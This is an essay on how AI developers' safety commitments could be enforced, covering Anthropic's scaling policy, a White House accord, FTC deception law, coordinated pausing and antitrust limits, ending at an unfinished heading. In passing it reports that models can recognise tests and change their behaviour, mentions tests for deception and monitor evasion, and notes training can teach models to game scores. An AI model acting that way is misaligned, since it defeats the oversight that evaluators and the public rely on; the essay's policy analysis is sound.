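# Permanent authorities and ad hoc redress for AI developers' safety commitments

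## What a safety commitment is and what enforcing one requires

A safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to test, safeguard, disclose or hold back a model. The developer may make it alone, jointly with others, or under a law. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are called frontier developers because they build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, frontier developers have published commitments about the worst uses and failures of their models, such as helping with biological weapons or sabotaging the people who run them.

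When a developer breaks such a promise, someone has to notice, complain, judge and impose a consequence. One option is a permanent authority, which has its own staff, budget and rules and handles every case in its field. A legislature can also give that body the exclusive power to enforce those rules. The other option is ad hoc redress, in which the parties arrange a panel, a negotiation or a countermeasure for the case at hand. The complainant may be a rival company. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two designs is older than AI and concerns whom people can trust to judge and why anyone obeys a judge.

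### What developers have promised

The basic form is the if-then commitment, and a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives an example. If tests show that a model could coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and strip of safeguards) only where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can meet neither condition must hold the model back until it can.

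Sixteen companies accepted a version of this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the pledge but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany it. By December 2025 four more companies had joined and twelve had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. The pledge had created no body that could hold the other eight signatories accountable.

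The twelve published frameworks differ a good deal. METR found that all of them include safeguards on deployment, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

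Anthropic's framework shows how much a developer can change such a text. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, in 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The company rewrote the framework in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still includes a conditional promise to delay. The promise applies, for example, when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor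 is close, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

### Which clauses a developer can break

One clause in the July policy reads, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is Anthropic's public assessment of the dangers of its models. Anyone can check this promise by comparing publication dates. Another clause requires each report to be published within thirty days of the date it describes. The second report described models as of 15 July 2026 and came out on 14 August, exactly thirty days later.

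For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, but it concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A judge could find that a developer had offered no argument, but could hardly find that an argument was too weak without first inventing a standard for strength.

Even when a threshold is numerical, it can be hard to tell whether it has been met. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and that comparison rate is a guess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports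 that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its safety document for its newest model, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold.

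Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but the combination matters for enforcement. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The text can be read either way on whether a finding about future models triggers this requirement, and nobody outside the company has authority to decide which reading is correct.

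A precise clause can also be broken without outsiders knowing. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait fourteen days before using a newly trained model in research on later models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A breach would be easy to define, but only someone with access to the company's internal records could detect one.

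Developers can also amend their own commitments. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The same company found the breach, weighed it and rewrote the rule, though the change may well have been sensible. A larger case followed in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released a model under the third level without the full definition. The company called the 2023 text outdated and later replied that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the promised "warning sign" tests were still missing.

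The blogger TheZvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rewriting a promise breaks it when people relied on it in making important decisions, and treats the 2026 text as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite, answers that the company always kept the right to revise and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals made none. The defence is right about the wording, but the reliance TheZvi describes is a good reason for any enforcer to require notice before a change and to judge each decision by the version in force when the developer made it.

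### Six questions for any enforcement arrangement

Enforcing a safety commitment requires settling who detects a breach, who may complain (lawyers call this right standing), who decides, what the sanction is, who pays and appoints the decider, and who reviews the decision. These questions are a practical version of an older test of accountability, which Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent forum can demand a justification, and that the forum can impose consequences. Rost adds that the forum must be independent and must have shown that it enforces.

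Anthropic's policy supplies a set of answers for a company that polices itself.

| Question | Answer under Anthropic's policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who detects a breach? | Staff, who can report anonymously, and an outside firm that reviews procedure about once a year |
| Who may complain? | Staff; outsiders have no formal channel |
| Who decides? | The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, interprets the policy; this officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports |
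| What is the sanction? | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action", with no fixed penalty |
| Who pays and appoints the decider? | Anthropic |
| Who reviews the decision? | The board, which receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance; no outside appeal exists |

Detection is the weakest part of enforcement, even for the company itself. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Rost raises the harder problem that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to weights and training logs may not reveal what a model would do outside the test.

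A body that enforces safety commitments can be permanent, exclusive or independent, and public debate tends to confuse these properties. A body is permanent if it exists before the dispute and continues after it. It is exclusive if nobody else may enforce the same rule. It is independent if its income, appointment and tenure do not depend on the parties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds a permanent post and is the only one who interprets the policy, but works for the company being judged. A retired judge whom two companies hire for a single dispute is temporary, yet may be quite independent if both pay equally and neither can dismiss the judge alone. A public regulator is permanent but not exclusive if private parties can also sue to enforce the same rule. An argument for one property is therefore not an argument for the others. For example, secure funding helps make a regulator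 independent, but it is not a reason to make that regulator the only enforcer.

### When breaking a promise pays

A penalty deters a calculating company only if the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction exceeds the gain from the breach:

*p × S > G*

The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its standard form in 1968. Suppose a developer has promised six weeks of testing before each release and would earn an extra $60 million by skipping them. If outsiders would discover the omission one time in twenty, the fine must exceed $1.2 billion to deter it. If an inspector on the premises raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine above $120 million would be enough. Better detection thus allows a much smaller fine, which matters where a law caps fines or a company could not pay a large one.

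In practice, *p* depends on four steps. Somebody must notice the breach, somebody with standing must complain, the decider must find against the developer, and the sanction must survive review. If each step succeeds half the time, *p* is about 6 percent. *S* can include delay, lost contracts and lost reputation as well as money. *G* is the hardest to estimate, because a developer may value a lead over its rivals far more than a few weeks' revenue. The formula covers only deliberate breaches. The prospect of a larger fine might have prompted closer checks on those classifiers, but nobody had weighed the eleven-month gap against a penalty.

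### Locke's case for a common judge

John Locke set out the classic argument for a standing authority in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagines people without a government, each with the right to punish wrongs. In section 13 he grants the objection that people judge badly in their own cases. Self-love makes them lenient towards themselves and their friends, while passion and revenge make them punish others too harshly. Sections 124 to 126 list what these people lack: a settled and known law, "a known and indifferent judge", and a power to carry out the sentence.

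Locke's diagnosis fits frontier developers fairly well. A developer can amend its own framework, so the law is not settled, and its own officer rules on breaches. Rivals would also be poor judges, because they gain when a competitor has to stop. Locke's warning that people punish others too harshly applies to rivals as much as his warning about people's leniency toward themselves applies to the developer.

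In the same section 13, Locke also warns that absolute monarchs are only men, and that a ruler who judges his own case and answers to nobody leaves people worse off than they were without government. This argument establishes the need for a third party, but an arbitrator whom the parties pick for one dispute would meet that need. The case for permanence has to come from Locke's other two requirements, a known law and the power to execute judgments, which are hard to create anew for each dispute.

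### The merchants' court

Enforcement may not require that power to execute. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, a 1990 paper by the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, presents a model in which a judge without any force keeps traders honest. The model is set at the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants from distant towns traded with people they might never meet again.

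In each round, every trader meets a new partner. For illustration, two honest partners earn 10 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 15, and the victim loses 10. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In a single meeting, a trader does better by cheating whatever the partner does, so trade collapses.

With the judge added, a trader may pay 1 before dealing to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record. A victim who asked beforehand may complain after a bad deal, at some cost. The judge establishes who cheated and awards damages. The judge cannot force the cheater to pay, but records the judgment if it goes unpaid. At the next fair, the new partner asks, learns of the unpaid judgment and will not deal honestly with the cheater, so a trader who refuses to pay loses all future honest trade.

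Whether that loss is large enough depends on patience. Each future round is worth 10 minus the fee of 1, so 9. If a trader values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one, the whole future is worth 9*δ*/(1 − *δ*), or 81 when *δ* is 0.9. Cheating brings 5 more than honesty. The judgment *J*, if it costs the cheater just its face value, must therefore satisfy

*max(5, c) ≤ J ≤ 81*

where *c* is what a complaint costs the victim. With a judgment below 5, a trader would cheat, pay and still come out ahead. Below *c*, victims would not bother to complain. Above 81, the cheater would rather leave the fairs for good. For an impatient trader with *δ* at 0.3 the future is worth only about 3.9, and no judgment works at all.

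The result holds only under demanding conditions. Checking the record has to be cheap, and traders need a reason to do it. In the model, they have one because only those who checked can complain. The victim must know of the fraud and expect compensation, and the judge must be able to tell who cheated. Cheaters must not be able to return under a new name. The judge must also be honest. In an extension of the model, the judge can demand bribes, and the prospect of losing future fees can prevent this.

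Frontier developers easily meet some of these conditions, because they are few, well known and unable to change their names unnoticed, but they do not meet others. When a developer skips a promised safety test, the danger falls largely on people who do no business with it and so have none to withdraw, while its customers may be pleased to get the AI model early. Outsiders often cannot tell that the test was skipped. A developer that expects the leader in AI to win a lasting advantage also cares little about later rounds, like the impatient trader. The theoretical model would apply better to promises between developers, or to cases where governments and large buyers refused to deal with a company after an adverse finding.

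The merchants' court, which people sometimes cite in favour of ad hoc justice, only partly supports it. The judge in the model cannot use force, but keeps a single record that every trader consults year after year. Without that record, a cheater could find a new partner who had not heard about the cheating.

### Capture and bias

A permanent enforcer gives the industry a lasting body to influence, which creates a risk of capture. An enforcer is captured when it is steered toward the interests of those it polices, or of the politicians who control it. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule worth millions to each of a few firms costs each member of the public very little, so the firms organise, lobby and supply politicians with votes and money, while the public has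 too little at stake to follow the subject. This does not require bribery, or even bad faith. The conditions for it are close to ideal in frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers, all very rich, and few outsiders can follow the subject.

A decider is biased when interest, appointment or affiliation inclines them toward one side in a particular case. Bias is the more familiar danger in ad hoc arrangements, where a party often helps choose the judge. METR's work for Anthropic shows these pressures in a mild form. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee, but developers have given it model access and usage credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic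 could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The resulting reviews do not look deferential. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, states that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Still, a veto can influence a reviewer even if no one uses it, and a developer that dislikes one reviewer can look for another next time. Anthropic's policy is to select the reviewers for compulsory reviews with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, and to exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company.

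In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for regulatory capture called tripartism. The state admits a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the firm. The group receives all the information the regulator has, joins their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A firm then gains little by winning over the regulator, because the group can see the lenient deal and bring the case itself. Ayres and Braithwaite also let rival organisations compete for the group's position, so that one can replace it if it grows too friendly with the industry.

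The scheme has drawbacks, which its inventors acknowledged. A zealous group may demand punishment for every slip and wreck the cooperation through which regulators often get firms to comply. In AI, the first element, full information, is also the hardest to grant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, which the company said could speed up other developers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in secrecy, but its reason is not frivolous, since a leak could help the least careful competitor. A public-interest group could accept confidentiality duties, as Anthropic's outside reviewers already do. Those reviewers can see a great deal and publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no vote on a release and no right to bring a case.

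## Agreements among the developers themselves

Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, but developers have also made joint promises. These give each developer a reason to check whether the others keep them, and may let developers respond to a breach without waiting for a regulator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

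Each company committed to setting up four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, the company must have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, check for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, and accepted that it might make sense to make the four layers law later.

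The accord has no penalty for breaches and no procedure for complaints about them. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it created no new regulatory requirements. None of the four layers entitles one signatory to inspect another or read another's audit. Each company picks its own auditor, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers a strength because it avoids government licensing. Letting companies choose their own auditors also invites bias. Because the accord sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same controls without either making a mistake.

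Opinions differed on how much the signed accord had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has separately proposed legislation, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain what it would do.

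### Treating a broken promise as deception

American consumer law might provide the sanction that the accord lacks. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. For more than two decades it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including promises that no statute required.

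The same reasoning could apply to the accord. If a signatory told customers that an independent evaluator checks its controls when it had never hired one, that would be a false statement of fact about the product. The accord also states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a company could hardly argue that it had never addressed the promise to consumers.

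Other breaches would be harder to pursue. Whether a company's controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide. A company that announced a change of policy before making it would also have a fair defence, at least against customers who signed up afterwards. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, but a developer could try to rebut this by showing that its business customers had never considered its biosecurity controls.

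A first case of deception typically ends in an order to stop, and large fines follow only if the company then violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A delay like that matters for a safety commitment, because the first breach may be the one that does the damage. If the FTC does nothing, rivals and members of the public cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. State attorneys general can act, but only under their own states' laws.

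The FTC is already investigating AI developers. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and a spokesperson confirmed it the day after the accord. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than fifty pages each. A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the agency was seeking documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, since the FTC would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the inquiry began before the accord and concerns possible harm to consumers, and no report describes it as an attempt to enforce the accord.

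Politics may keep the FTC from enforcing the accord even-handedly. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he belongs to the administration that brokered the accord and took credit for it. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that he has also accused AI companies of frightening Americans to obtain a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. The Cato Institute worries more about arbitrary power than about leniency. Because the accord lists no sanctions, companies cannot know whether a breach would bring a lawsuit, a fine or an export ban, and the government could choose the penalty based on which companies it dislikes.

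### How companies kept earlier pledges

The accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023, which Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside group attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

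The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. On protecting model weights from theft, eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the study gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports are too low to produce that average.) All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising.

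A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that they found a breach. A company may have strong security and good reasons not to describe it. Some high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell whether the pledge changed what the companies did. They attribute much of this uncertainty to the pledge's vague wording and its lack of any mechanism for monitoring or reporting. The 2026 accord improves on the pledge by requiring an outside auditor, although the auditor reports to the company's board.

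After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of environmental and safety management, but the association did not punish those that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of chemical plants whose owners had not joined, adjusting for size and line of business. They found no sign that the programme had sped up improvement, and members were improving more slowly than non-members.

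King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. The public judges the chemical industry as a whole, so a careless member benefits from the programme's good name while others do the work of earning it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with later data in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. A federal inventory of toxic releases allowed outsiders to measure chemical plants' performance, and AI developers have no equivalent. If a public record of that quality did not make companies keep a promise they could break without penalty, the accord's private audit reports are unlikely to do so by themselves.

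### Pausing together

Developers might supply the missing sanction by acting against one another. The most detailed plan for joint action is in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this plan, each frontier model is tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Work resumes once the developers have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

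Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) sets them out to consider their legality. The versions differ considerably in what happens to a developer that continues anyway.

| Version | What the developers undertake | Who could act against one that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; they pause under public pressure | Customers, the press and the public |
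| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission outside tests, report failures to one another and pause | The other developers, as parties to the contract |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, each with a promise to pause when any participant's model fails | The auditor, as the other party to each contract |
| Pausing requirement | Whatever a law or regulation prescribes | A public authority or court |

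The plan addresses a weakness of individual promises. A developer that finds a danger in its own model and stops alone falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If all of them stop, a developer can report a danger honestly without falling behind. But then every developer bears the consequences of one company's failure. Each of the others will be tempted to argue that its own models are not "similar" to the one that failed, and somebody has to rule on that argument.

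Voluntary pausing has a poor record. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. The article also discusses an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." A pausing agreement or a mutual auditor could settle the trigger in advance. Choosing an adjudicator is harder, because every expert whom one developer trusts may have worked for another.

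### Letting rivals run the tests

Elon Musk told a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026 that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies should run their safety tests on one another's models, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. A developer would then no longer be the only one testing its own models.

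La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps. Each company gives its competitors access to a model before release. The competitors test it, especially for help with biological or nuclear weapons and for deceptive behaviour. If they find a problem and the developer does not fix it, they may make the problem public. Governments step in only when a company ignores serious warnings. Musk compared the arrangement to the way the American film industry rates its own films, and conceded that nobody could impose it on China.

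Competitors would make capable inspectors. They have the staff and computing power, they know where models tend to fail, and they have an incentive to find faults in a rival's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale, each running its own tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Musk's version would have competitors test models before release, when a finding could still stop it.

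Competition makes rivals keen to find each other's faults, but it also biases their judgment of how serious those faults are. Musk runs xAI, so he would be both a tester and one of those tested. Rivals may just as plausibly be too lenient, because when five companies test one another year after year, each knows that a harsh report on a competitor invites a harsh report in return. Requiring testers to give their raw results to a neutral expert before publishing would help with both biases. Musk's four steps don't include such an expert, and the only sanction before government intervention is bad publicity.

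### A shared ceiling and a disputed yardstick

OpenAI has proposed limits that would apply to all developers. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to staying below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports. In a broader statement on 30 November, OpenAI called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers having to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. It said the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model.

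The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ*

The better a model predicts the test data, the lower it scores. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. A ceiling could therefore be set as a number, which would greatly help an enforcer.

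Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December. He argued that the number misses much of what makes a model capable, because perplexity describes the model after its first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and this can make it much more capable without changing the number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures, which compare log-perplexity with Anthropic's own index of capability.

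| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting the first stage of training would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in unwanted ways. He preferred a combination of tools, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

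Pachocki had admitted several of these weaknesses, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. A more basic problem for enforcement is that developers use different test sets and training data, so a figure of 0.76 from one company is not comparable to the same figure from another. To find a breach, someone would have to keep a secret test set that all developers accepted and run it on models still in training.

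OpenAI's statement acknowledges that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" but does not name a judge, an inspector or a penalty. The company has a good argument for wanting shared rules. When it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, it could not know whether others were working to comparable standards. If no one inspected compliance with a shared limit, OpenAI would still not know.

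### Why retaliation is a poor sanction

Members of an agreement that no outsider enforces can still threaten to stop complying if another member cheats. A simple example shows when that threat works. Two developers, A and B, have each promised to run a costly safety test before every release. Their profits in each release cycle depend on whether each of them runs the test, and are given in millions of dollars with A's profit first.

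| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 100, 100 | 60, 130 |
| **A skips** | 130, 60 | 80, 80 |

In a single cycle each does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Over many cycles, B can promise to test as long as A does and to skip for ever once A has skipped. As in the merchants' model, *δ* is the weight A gives to the next cycle. If B always notices, A gains 30 now and loses 20 in every later cycle, so honesty pays when

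*20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30*

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.6. If B notices a skipped test only with probability *q*, the left side shrinks to *q* times its value. A patient company with *δ* at 0.9 then stays honest if B would notice one breach in six. At 0.7, B must notice almost two in three. Below 0.6, where a developer racing for a lasting lead may well be, no amount of inspection makes this threat sufficient.

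The example so far leaves out the harm to the public. Suppose that each skipped test exposes the public to an expected harm of $50 million. When A cheats, the public bears $50 million. If B retaliates by skipping its own test, that rises to $100 million in every cycle until the feud ends. Retaliation in a trade war mostly hurts the two sides' own economies, but here it repeats the original violation, and much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the agreement.

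Retaliation is nevertheless the punishment developers are most likely to use, because it benefits the developer that retaliates. Once A skips testing, B gets 80 by skipping it too and only 60 by testing. This makes the threat of retaliation believable, but it also gives B a reason to accuse A on weak evidence, since an alleged breach by A gives B a good excuse to drop an expensive safeguard.

Some published frameworks already make a developer's safety commitments depend on its rivals. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its own safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions slow a race to the bottom, but they still measure the company's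 safeguards against those of the least careful developer. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay likewise depends on its lead over rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints include Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that takes that view will find it hard to keep a safeguard that a competitor has dropped.

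A cash deposit would avoid the harm to the public because B could go on testing after a breach by A. If both developers deposited money with a third party and A forfeited $34 million in the cycle after its breach, then with *δ* at 0.9 it would lose slightly more than the $30 million it gained. If outsiders caught only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be about $67 million. Both sums are small compared with these companies' revenues. However, someone other than B would have to decide whether A has forfeited the deposit.

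### What antitrust law forbids

American competition law may prevent developers from agreeing on such measures. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes agreements "in restraint of trade" illegal. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. A pact to stop developing or releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

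The risk of an antitrust lawsuit rises with the strength of the commitment. In Felstead's analysis, voluntary pausing carries little risk, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. A pausing agreement carries considerable risk, because competitors promise one another that they will hold back products. Using a mutual auditor is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure still forces another to stop work. A pause required by law raises no antitrust problem.

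The notification, verification and penalties for defection that would make a contract to pause work would also, as Felstead observes, prove to a court that an agreement existed. If a developer sued a rival for breaking the contract, the court might well refuse to enforce it. OpenAI's proposed ceiling would face similar questions if developers made it binding. The accord's four layers are safer because each company promises to control its own models and none promises to hold anything back.

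Developers could not count on good intentions as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation against private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

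Punishing an offender together raises a separate problem, because it can amount to a group boycott. The leading case is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers and manufacturers, angry at cheap copies of their work, formed a guild whose members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, offered appeals, audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a banned shop. It had thus solved most of the enforcement problems that arise with developers' safety commitments. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the guild and would not consider the defence that copying was itself wrongful. The Court objected partly because the guild had made its own rules and set up private tribunals to punish violations, trespassing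 on the power of Congress.

The accord's signatories include the leading supplier of AI chips and Google, which rents out computing power on a large scale. If they agreed to cut off a developer that had broken its promises, the sanction would hurt, but it would also resemble the guild's. In the model of the merchants' court, traders also shun a cheat, but each of them decides separately after consulting the record. That difference matters in American law, so a public register of findings that each supplier could act on alone would be safer than a joint decision. Later cases have softened the rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expulsion from a buying cooperative is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something a competitor needs. The frontier developers and their suppliers would have trouble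 showing that they have neither market power nor such control.

### Safe harbours and the risk of collusion

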